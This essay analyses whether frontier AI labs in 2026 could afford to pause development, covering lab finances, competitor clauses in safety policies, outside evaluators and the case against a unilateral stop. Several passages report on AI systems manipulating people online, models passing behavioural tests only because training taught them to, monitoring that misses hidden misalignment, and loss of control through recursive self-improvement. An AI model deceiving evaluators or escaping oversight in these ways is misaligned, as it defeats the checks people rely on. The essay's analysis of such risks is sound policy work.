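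The nearest rival to the leading American labs is sometimes a Chinese lab. By the beginning of August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max had higher scores than any model from Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, and only OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead of them. If OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to stop that month, their joint lead over Moonshot would have been about 5 points, or four and a half months. Google has since improved its position with Gemini 4, but the example still shows that the top two labs may gain months by slowing down together, rather than the weeks one would gain alone.

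### Revenue and computing contracts

A lab that slows down may lose money long before a rival overtakes it. Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 gives a rough idea of how much a weak period costs. Mowshowitz thinks the practical quality of the company's models slipped for a time relative to OpenAI's, though he also mentions seasonal effects. Revenue still rose 47 percent, from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, accurately described this as a slowdown, since revenue had grown 144 percent the quarter before, but few companies would consider 47 percent growth in three months a crisis.

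If a pause had stopped that growth for one more quarter, Anthropic would have given up about $8 billion in revenue. It could have afforded the loss, since Mowshowitz estimates that it had about $131 billion in funds in October, and its share offering in November raised another $81 billion.

Customers might also stay through a short slowdown. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note for investors, estimates that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to twelve months, while the cost of switching suppliers lasts longer. Replacing Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, would take work because companies have built it into the systems they use to test and release software. Switching costs protect a lab's existing revenue more than its chances of winning new revenue, however, and some corporate customers were already looking at cheaper models in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic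 IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

Anthropic's computing contracts are a heavier burden. In its amended S-1, a stock-market filing submitted on November 2, the company reported about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Rijo describes these as commitments over the next two decades. Spread evenly, they would cost about $45 billion a year, two thirds of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Actual payments may be uneven, but a company with such contracts needs its revenue to keep growing, and it still owes the money if it slows its research.

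Slowing down could help a lab's finances at first. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. A lab that moved some chips from research to serving customers could rent less of the most expensive compute or sell more of its services. It would lose sales later, when its rivals had better models.

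### Investors and staff

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its capability gains relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth, EconoTimes reports. It also warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a passage quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In the November amendment, Anthropic added that it might soon meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

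Investors bought the shares despite the filing's warnings. Anthropic had expected a price of $70 to $78 and sold them at $83. They closed the first day at $97.17, according to *Anthropic's Nasdaq debut opens its books to public scrutiny* (Linford, 2026). But companies list every conceivable risk in such filings, and warning that safety might slow progress is very different from announcing that it will. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He also reads it as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Someone who bought shares on that understanding would see a long pause as a change of plan.

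Shareholders have limited power to prevent a slowdown. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives its seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect and remove a majority of the board. Outside investors therefore can't vote out managers who slow down. They can sell their shares, which can lower the share price and make it more expensive to raise money for the next data centre.

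A slowdown at several labs would affect many people besides their shareholders. Axios reported that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, so politicians and pension savers would notice too.

Staff losses are harder to estimate. Researchers who want to work with the strongest models could leave for a faster lab, and employees who own shares would lose money if the price fell. Those who left would take their knowledge, which would raise the rate of diffusion in Gan's formula just when the lab had slowed. Some researchers might join a slower lab because they approved of its caution. The employees' statement in July is a poor guide to how many would stay at a company that slowed alone, because they gave up little by signing it.

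### A lab that is not ahead

A lab that is level with its nearest rival has no lead, so by that measure it has no time to give up. If it slows down at all, it loses first place or falls further behind. After the November releases, both OpenAI and Anthropic may have been in this position.

OpenAI's experience in August suggests that a leading lab can give up a few weeks even when it isn't ahead. Its best released model was less than one point behind Claude Fable 5 on the index when it paused its largest planned training run for a few weeks. GPT-6 Astra, the model it had delayed, still went to the top of the index when it came out. However, OpenAI may have had an internal lead that outsiders couldn't see, and Anthropic might have pulled away if it had released a much stronger model that month.

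Labs further behind can sometimes slow their own research without losing much speed. In Gan's main scenario, the follower initially gets only 19 percent of its progress from its own research. If it halved that research, its progress would at first slow by less than 10 percent, because it would still learn from the leader. Its restraint would therefore gain the world little time.

A lab's lead limits how long it can slow down only if the lab insists on being first. A company willing to be second can slow down for as long as its money, customers and staff last, and Anthropic's reserves would cover far more than the few weeks that its lead over OpenAI might have allowed. Careful labs say they refuse to fall behind mainly because a less careful company would then be in front. Whether that would make the world less safe is a separate question from how long they could afford to slow down.

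## Company promises to stop, and their clauses about competitors

A lab that leads by a few weeks cannot stop development for long without losing its lead. If it promises to stop, outsiders need to know what it will do when a rival catches up.

An unconditional promise, such as "we will stop if our safeguards fall short", holds whatever rivals do. A conditional promise adds "if others do too" or "unless others race ahead". A statement of intent, such as "we would strongly consider stopping", describes what managers expect to do but doesn't commit them to it. Amodei made such a statement in November 2026, when he wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He named no test for deciding whether it is possible, and Anthropic would make that judgment itself.

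A competitor clause is a passage in a company's safety policy that makes its commitments depend on what rivals do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written one.

### Anthropic's pledge of 2023

The best-known promise to stop was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks that the company first published in September 2023. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

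The policy paired capability levels with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model was about to reach a new level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

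Anthropic's pledge always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through its versions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as when a bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, had a much wider exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

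From October 2024, Anthropic's promise to stop was conditional, but the condition was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise applied whatever rival companies did.

### What version 3.0 dropped, moved and added

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic now argued that the danger depends on what all developers do, and that a careful lab that paused alone could leave the world less safe. Anthropic separated the plans it expects to carry out whatever other companies do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

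The new version no longer includes the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, or the series of increasingly strict safety levels for future models. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause.

Anthropic turned several demanding safeguards from promises into recommendations. The most concrete is RAND Security Level 4, a standard for protecting a model's weights from state-backed thieves. Anthropic also used to promise that once a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It now recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" for safety, and only once models reach a higher level of research ability.

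Anthropic committed to keeping its existing protections, known as ASL-3, regardless of what its rivals do. These protections include filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, limits on who can bypass those filters, and defences against theft.

Version 3.0 also introduced two kinds of public document. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it has not released, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify continuing. It must admit when it considers the risk high in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable, not as hard commitments. For example, by January 2027 it planned to build a system that finds ways around its weapons filters better than all the participants in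 its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal on October 6, 2026, by its own assessment.

### What Anthropic promises if its rivals are careful

The competitor clause moved from a footnote to an appendix, Appendix A. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, keeps it, with commitments for three situations:

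- *Anthropic is ahead.* It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- *All competitors are careful.* There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay its own work if necessary.
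- *One competitor has a better safeguard.* If Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

A "highly capable" model here is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, so a model that is dangerous only because it could help build weapons does not count.

The two commitments to delay will rarely apply. The leading labs' models are so close in capability that Anthropic could seldom have clear evidence that no rival would soon catch up. And a single careless competitor releases it from the commitment to match careful ones. If four rivals had comparable models and each independently had an 80 percent chance of showing that its model was safe, the chance that all four would do so would be 41 percent.

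A conditional promise can still be better than an unconditional one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, a firm holds back only if it expects its rival to respond to any speeding up by speeding up too. But their firms start out at the safe pace, whereas Anthropic's clause applies only once others have shown that they are careful. If two labs had identical clauses, both might hold back because each had seen evidence of the other's care. But neither clause would require its lab to move first, so both might also press on because neither had produced such evidence.

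In April, Anthropic narrowed this gap in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) by adding a statement of intent that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix does not cover.

### The threshold Anthropic crossed in November

Anthropic's threshold for automated research changed three times in 2026. In February, the company set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In April, it changed the threshold so that it would be met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress was, plausibly because of automation, twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI.

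The July version made the second alternative harder to meet. Progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest pace Anthropic had sustained without AI's help, measured over at least three generations of models. Further acceleration must also seem likely, whereas the April version required only that it could happen. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that a steady pace of progress doesn't qualify, even if the pace would have fallen without AI's help. This reason is fair, but Anthropic was changing the threshold as it got closer to meeting it.

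On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about a trend.

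The policy did not require Anthropic to stop. Anthropic's plan for this stage is to attempt ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development and search them for threats, test its models' behaviour systematically, and report the results subject to outside review. The commitment to delay while ahead hardly applied either, because Anthropic had not identified a particular model that crossed the line and had no clear lead over OpenAI. Under version 2.2, a comparable finding would have given Anthropic a harder choice between showing that its safeguards were adequate, pausing, and openly using its exception.

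### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was binding and then withdrawn it when it became inconvenient. Williams and Freund agree that the company gave this impression and failed to correct it. They add that some people think the pledge was less conditional than Anthropic now suggests.

In its defence, Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it published the new version. It also wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, having to pause while careless rivals moved ahead. So there is no known case in which the old policy required a pause and Anthropic refused. But people relied on the pledge because it was supposed to hold even when keeping it hurt the company. If a company can withdraw such a promise shortly before it has to keep it, outsiders get little more than advance notice that it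 won't pause.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably. They see the loss of the pledge as a real drawback, because a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. A report of high risk will not have the same effect if the company carries on. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return.

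Comparing the new policy with the alternatives changed their minds. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If it kept the pledge but used the exception instead of pausing, it would have a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause. The two researchers prefer an honest policy to a strict one that nobody will follow. They still think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models.

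The events of November somewhat support the argument about honesty. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, and it might have been slower to do so if the announcement had required it to stop.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. The promise was unusual because most clauses about competitors let a company be less careful because of its rivals.

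OpenAI has promised to stop competing with any project that shares its values and is close to building AGI first, but it can easily avoid having to do so. OpenAI decides which projects share its values and how close they are, and when two labs are level, neither is clearly about to succeed before the other. In 2026 OpenAI was still competing with every other frontier lab.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger in the world has changed, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

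A year earlier, Google DeepMind took a similar approach to Anthropic's in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because they do much less good if only one developer adopts them. It wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. It did not attach conditions like OpenAI's, such as a duty to announce a change or to stay safer than the rival.

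### One dangerous model under five policies

Suppose a lab has finished a model that could help a well-funded team create a new biological weapon. The model has good filters against misuse, but the lab's policy requires or recommends defences that would stop a state from stealing the model, and those will take three more months to build. A week ago, a rival released an equally capable model with no safeguards.

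| Policy | Can the lab release now? | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Almost certainly not | Only if global catastrophe is imminent and the model would help to prevent it |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Yes, by using the exception | It must press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Yes | It must keep its ASL-3 protections and publish an analysis of the risk |
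| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes, by adjusting its requirements | It must announce this, judge the added risk to be small and stay safer than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Yes | Its adoption of the missing defence may depend on other companies |

Under version 3.4, if Anthropic justified the release mainly by comparing its model with its rival's, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust would also have to approve the risk report. The Trust is an outside body that can appoint most of the board.

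There is a reasonable case for releasing the model, because anyone who wants to build a weapon can already use the rival's, and a second, better protected model adds little to the danger. But if the rival regrets its release and has not published the weights, it may still be able to withdraw its model. Withdrawing it would be useless if someone had stolen the second model. The release also gives a third lab two examples to cite in defense of its own release.

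OpenAI's rule that it must stay safer than the rival limits how far its safeguards can fall, but the least careful company can still set the standard for the others. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, OpenAI's framework called for 90, and the rival released a model at 20. OpenAI could then release at 30 if it judged the added risk to be small, and a third lab with the same rule could release at 21.

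If the model had instead crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research, none of the three situations in the stricter parts of Appendix A would apply. Anthropic would not be ahead, its competitor would not be careful, and the competitor would have no better safeguard to copy. Only Anthropic's statement that it would strongly consider pausing would still apply.

### What holds a company to its word

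Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what the company does next. The board and the trust normally receive the decision afterwards. The board must approve any change to the policy but only has to consult the trust.

The trust's main power is that it can replace board members who give up too much safety. This threat is strong but slow to carry out, and the policy gives the trust no right to halt a training run. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers.

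Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation protects directors who decide to slow down but does not require them to, since they could also conclude that the public benefits most if Anthropic stays ahead.

Employees may be a more immediate check. At least 200 of them see each risk report without redactions, and they would notice if the public version were misleading. Staff can report violations anonymously, including to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promises not to retaliate, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

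All these checks work better against a secret breach of the policy than against an open change to it, because the managers and the board break no rule if they agree to weaken the policy and publish the new text.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are meant to make outsiders less dependent on what a company chooses to publish. In September 2026, Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work alongside employees in some banks. The evaluators would check whether a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models.

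By October 15, Anthropic had started giving a team from METR employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

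Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the evaluators can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. Anthropic can still make them remove some sensitive information, as it did with METR's November study of the company's pace. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence.

The critic SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison with banks in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is not really independent, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw.

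Anthropic has a partial answer to the charge about independence. Its policy on outside reviews of its risk reports excludes anyone who has a financial interest in the company, or who is related to, in a relationship with or living with an employee. Friendship and a shared office don't disqualify a reviewer. The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank supervisor has legal authority, whereas METR is on site because Anthropic invited it and can embarrass the company but not stop a training run.

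### METR's verdict on the risk report

METR has been willing to criticise its host, Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. The review came out on October 20 but used older terms. The three reviewers saw only the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither.

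Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk was low because the company's models probably could not do much harm in secret, were very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, and had safeguards that would probably catch many of the remaining problems. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

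If a lab's models are safe mainly because they are weak, that safety diminishes as they improve. A company that promises to stop when the danger becomes too great must be able to tell when that happens. If its tests can miss the danger, it could keep its promise faithfully and still go too far. In a similar case, Anthropic told investors on November 2 that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration in the pace of research until after it had happened.

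Better access alone won't solve this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of how AI might escape human control is too young for auditing in the usual sense. Auditors check claims against a standard, but companies rarely make claims about this risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure it. A model may also do well on a behavioural test only because it learned in training to pass such tests. On this view, evaluators who base their conclusions on secret evidence are asking the public to trust their judgement instead of the company's.

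### What Anthropic did without a promise

In autumn 2026 Anthropic took several steps that its policy did not require. Cotra notes that Anthropic, like OpenAI, reported slowing its reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents with misbehaving models. On November 30, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights and improve its alignment work. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had forced the delay and that Amodei was prepared to extend it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

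Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier, so the pause won't set it back much unless it lasts. The company can also still use new models in its own research during a release pause.

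After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. The wait is an experiment, and its effect depends on how much better the new model is at research. If the new model would speed up the work by 20 percent, Anthropic loses less than three days of progress, because researchers keep using the old model in the meantime. If it would double the speed, the loss is a full 14 days.

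## The argument that a careful lab should not stop alone

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave up weeks of progress for safety, but it did not stop. Its reason for not stopping alone is an argument that many people at frontier labs accept. It has four premises:

1. If a careful lab stops, the other labs go on at nearly the same speed.
2. A less careful lab then leads.
3. The risk of catastrophe depends a great deal on which lab leads.
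4. A lab that falls behind loses its safety research and its influence on the industry.

A careful lab that stops alone therefore makes the world less safe.

Anthropic published this argument twice in 2026. In February, the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) described what might happen if one developer paused and the others did not: "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers could no longer do their safety research. In June, Anthropic wrote that a single lab could pause immediately, but that this would mainly "change who the front-runner is". Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

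Employees apply the same reasoning to themselves. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers who feel trapped because they think less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

The argument assumes that rivals would not slow down too, since if they did, the world would gain time whoever was in front. It also assumes that it matters who is in front, since otherwise the world would lose nothing when the lead changed hands. The loss of research and influence is separate, and would count even if the new leader were just as careful. None of this is a reason against stopping together, so someone can accept every premise and still want the whole field to slow down.

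### Anthropic's option to pause

Anthropic took that position in its June statement, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the company's research institute. They thought AI development would probably reach a stage where AI does most of the work while people choose the research directions and judge the results. They could not rule out full recursive self-improvement, in which the small faults of today's models might build up over generations until people lose control.

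Favaro and Clark wrote that slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, and that the world should have the option of a temporary pause. They thought a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. They would also need rules for what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Checking is hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. Favaro and Clark expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause if a reliable system of checks existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

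This was a forecast of Anthropic's own behaviour, and it depended on a condition that nobody could yet meet. According to The Irish Times (2026), the company had just filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, a month after investors valued it at $965 billion. A company in that position has an obvious reason to prefer a joint pause later to pausing alone now. That interest is a good reason to check the argument's premises, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

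OpenAI took a different position that week, writing that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. This is an objection to companies deciding for everyone else. It gives OpenAI no reason to keep its own pace, because a lab that slows only itself is not deciding for the others.

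### Would the others carry on?

Amodei himself conceded a point against the first premise in his November essay, writing that a company that is ahead "also accelerates the field". If so, a leader that stops should slow its rivals down somewhat.

A leading lab speeds up its rivals by giving them something to copy or beat, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT and with its 2024 reasoning models. If a tenth of the rivals' speed came from the leader and disappeared when the leader stopped, the progress they now make in a year would take them 13.3 months.

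The effect is probably smaller than that when two labs are evenly matched, as OpenAI and Anthropic roughly were in November 2026. If one stopped, rivals could still copy and chase the other, and they would keep what they had already learned. Gan's model of three evenly matched labs also gives only a modest slowdown among the rivals. This objection is therefore strongest against a lab with a long lead and little competition.

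Most people who propose a unilateral pause hope it would persuade other labs and governments to take the danger seriously. In one version, Anthropic would stop all capability research for about three months and put its people and chips into safety. It would let outsiders verify this, explain publicly what danger it saw, and ask the other labs to join. Rivals and governments would find this warning harder to dismiss than one from a company that kept building, because Anthropic would be giving up billions of dollars in revenue to make it.

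No lab has tried stopping alone, so the evidence on how rivals would respond is indirect. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the idea of a voluntary one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). But Amodei had not stopped anything, and Altman's support did not require him to stop anything either. Both companies released stronger models in November. If Anthropic had stopped at a real loss to itself, OpenAI might have responded more seriously or offered the same polite support.

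OpenAI's pause in August is the closest thing to a test of this argument. Anthropic also slowed some of its training in 2026, but it may have been reacting to incidents with its own models rather than to OpenAI's pause. Neither company's slowdown led to a halt across the industry.

A lab that wanted others to follow its pause would need to show them the evidence that led it to stop. If it announced only that its safety methods were inadequate, rivals could call the pause a publicity stunt or an attempt to win regulation that would hold them back. Convincing evidence might include a model repeatedly defeating every known method of control while independent testers watch. Publishing such evidence is also risky, because details of what a model can do may help others build one like it.

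Timing also matters because a lab can probably pause alone only once. If it restarted after three months with the problem unsolved, people would take its next warning less seriously. Some who want labs to stop eventually therefore think an early pause would be a waste, and would wait until researchers at several labs shared the same specific fear. But if AI research speeds up as much as the labs expect, there may be little time between when the evidence convinces everyone and when stopping no longer helps.

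### Every lab can think it is the careful one

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also criticizes the argument. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) observes that each American company believes it must get there first because only it will use the technology morally. American companies apply the same reasoning to countries, saying that China must not get there before the United States.

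If three labs each consider themselves the most careful, at least two are mistaken. Yet all three will conclude in good faith that they must not stop. Because this reasoning leads every lab to keep racing, it cannot reliably identify which ones should.

A defender can reply that the careful lab isn't wrong just because careless labs copy its reasoning, and that a good doctor should not stop practising because bad doctors also think they are good. That is true, but examinations, licences and records of past results help patients tell good doctors from bad ones. A lab that relies on the argument needs evidence that would convince an outsider it is more careful than other labs.

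There is little evidence so far that Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI. METR credited the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited capabilities, not to the company's safeguards. Benton, who worked on those safeguards, notes that Anthropic's models have manipulated people on the internet, and thinks the company is partly lucky to have had no incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI carried out the best documented safety pause of the year. Someone could reasonably rank either company first. If the two are about equally careful, Anthropic cannot justify racing OpenAI by saying that a less careful lab would otherwise lead, though it could still say this about some of the labs behind them.

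### Does it matter who leads?

Amodei thinks the danger from AI depends greatly on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, what safeguards they test, and whether they are willing to hold it back. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He adds that well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others have built carelessly.

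One difficulty with this argument is that the labs are so close together that a less careful follower may match a careful leader's capabilities within weeks. The leader's good conduct doesn't make the follower's model any safer. It helps only if the leader uses those weeks to protect other people, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, rather than just to build the next model.

Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to believe good engineering and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, because otherwise Amodei could not justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but he doubts they will be enough for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

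How much it matters which company leads depends partly on how hard such systems are to control. If control is easy, even a fairly careless company will probably manage it, because no company wants to lose control of its own product. If nobody can yet control them, the careful lab will fail too. The leader matters most between these extremes, where a few extra months of testing or a better method decides the outcome. Bengio places the world near the hard end, writing that no country or company is prepared to build AI safely. If he is right, having a careful lab in the lead would not protect anyone.

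Misuse can happen even if a company keeps perfect control of its AI. The company could sell it without filters against weapons research, or use it to gain power over everyone else. Someone who worries mainly about misuse has more reason to care who leads than someone who worries mainly about losing control of AI.

### How likely would success have to be?

One calculation can combine the disagreements about rivals and about leaders. Let $a$ be the chance of catastrophe if the careful lab leads, $b$ the chance if a less careful lab leads, and $c$ the chance if the whole field slows down. Let $q$ be the chance that the careful lab will lead if it keeps going, and $m$ the chance that it slows the whole field by stopping.

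If the lab keeps going, the risk is $qa + (1-q)b$. If it stops, the risk is $mc + (1-m)b$. Stopping is safer when

$$m > q\,\frac{b-a}{b-c}$$

Suppose the risk is 20 percent if the less careful lab leads and 5 percent if everyone slows down, and the careful lab has an even chance of leading if it continues. If its leadership would lower the risk to 8 percent, stopping is safer only if it has more than a 40 percent chance of getting the others to slow down. If its leadership would lower the risk only to 16 percent, a 14 percent chance is enough.

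These numbers are invented, but they show why people may disagree about a unilateral stop even if they agree that it would probably not influence other labs. Those who still want to try it will be the ones who think the careful lab is only slightly safer than its competitors, rather than much safer.

The formula leaves out the important possibility that a lab that stays in front might also bring about a general slowdown, by using its reputation and its contacts in government. The lab should therefore compare its chances of achieving this inside and outside the race. An opponent of stopping might say that governments listen to Anthropic because it builds some of the best models in the world. A supporter might answer that governments have been listening for years and the race has still become faster.

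### Safety research without the newest models

A lab that stops training stronger models can continue its safety research for a while, because it still has its existing models, staff and chips. If Amodei is right about how much current models can teach researchers, the lab could do valuable safety work for a year or more.

A lab that stops alone would fall behind over time. Some faults may appear only in more capable systems, and the lab could not study them with its old models unless a rival gave it access. Its customers would gradually move to better products, leaving it with less money for chips. A lab can reduce these losses by stopping for a fixed period, but then it gains much less time than it wanted.

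Investors have so far been relaxed about short delays. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced in November that it was holding back its next model. Investors may have taken the delay as a sign of a strong model or good management. They would probably react differently to a company that stopped for a year with no date for restarting.

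Safety research also goes on outside the frontier labs. Bengio's Montreal nonprofit, LawZero, aims to build AI that is safe by design. He reports that Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in the autumn of 2026. If Anthropic's July estimate held for the whole first half of the year, its safety research used at most about $400 million of compute in those six months. LawZero's effort is not negligible by comparison, though its money has to pay for everything and Anthropic's figure covers only compute.

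### The race to the top

The claim that a lab needs to be near the front to influence others rests largely on what Amodei calls the race to the top, in which a lab shows that responsible practices are possible and gives other companies a commercial reason to copy them. He stresses that this is different from building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

He describes several ways one company can influence others. It can publish its technical safety methods for others to use. Good practices attract good staff, so competitors adopt the same practices to recruit them. Customers and journalists may ask why one company does something that another does not. Detailed public reports on risk help outsiders oversee the whole industry.

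Amodei describes recruiting in the most detail. He writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This is a plausible mechanism, because the best AI researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. But Amodei does not name a practice that spread in this way, and a company that becomes interested in a practice may not adopt it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that a candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for, even if it didn't affect their choice. The rejected company may then get a false idea of what recruits care about.

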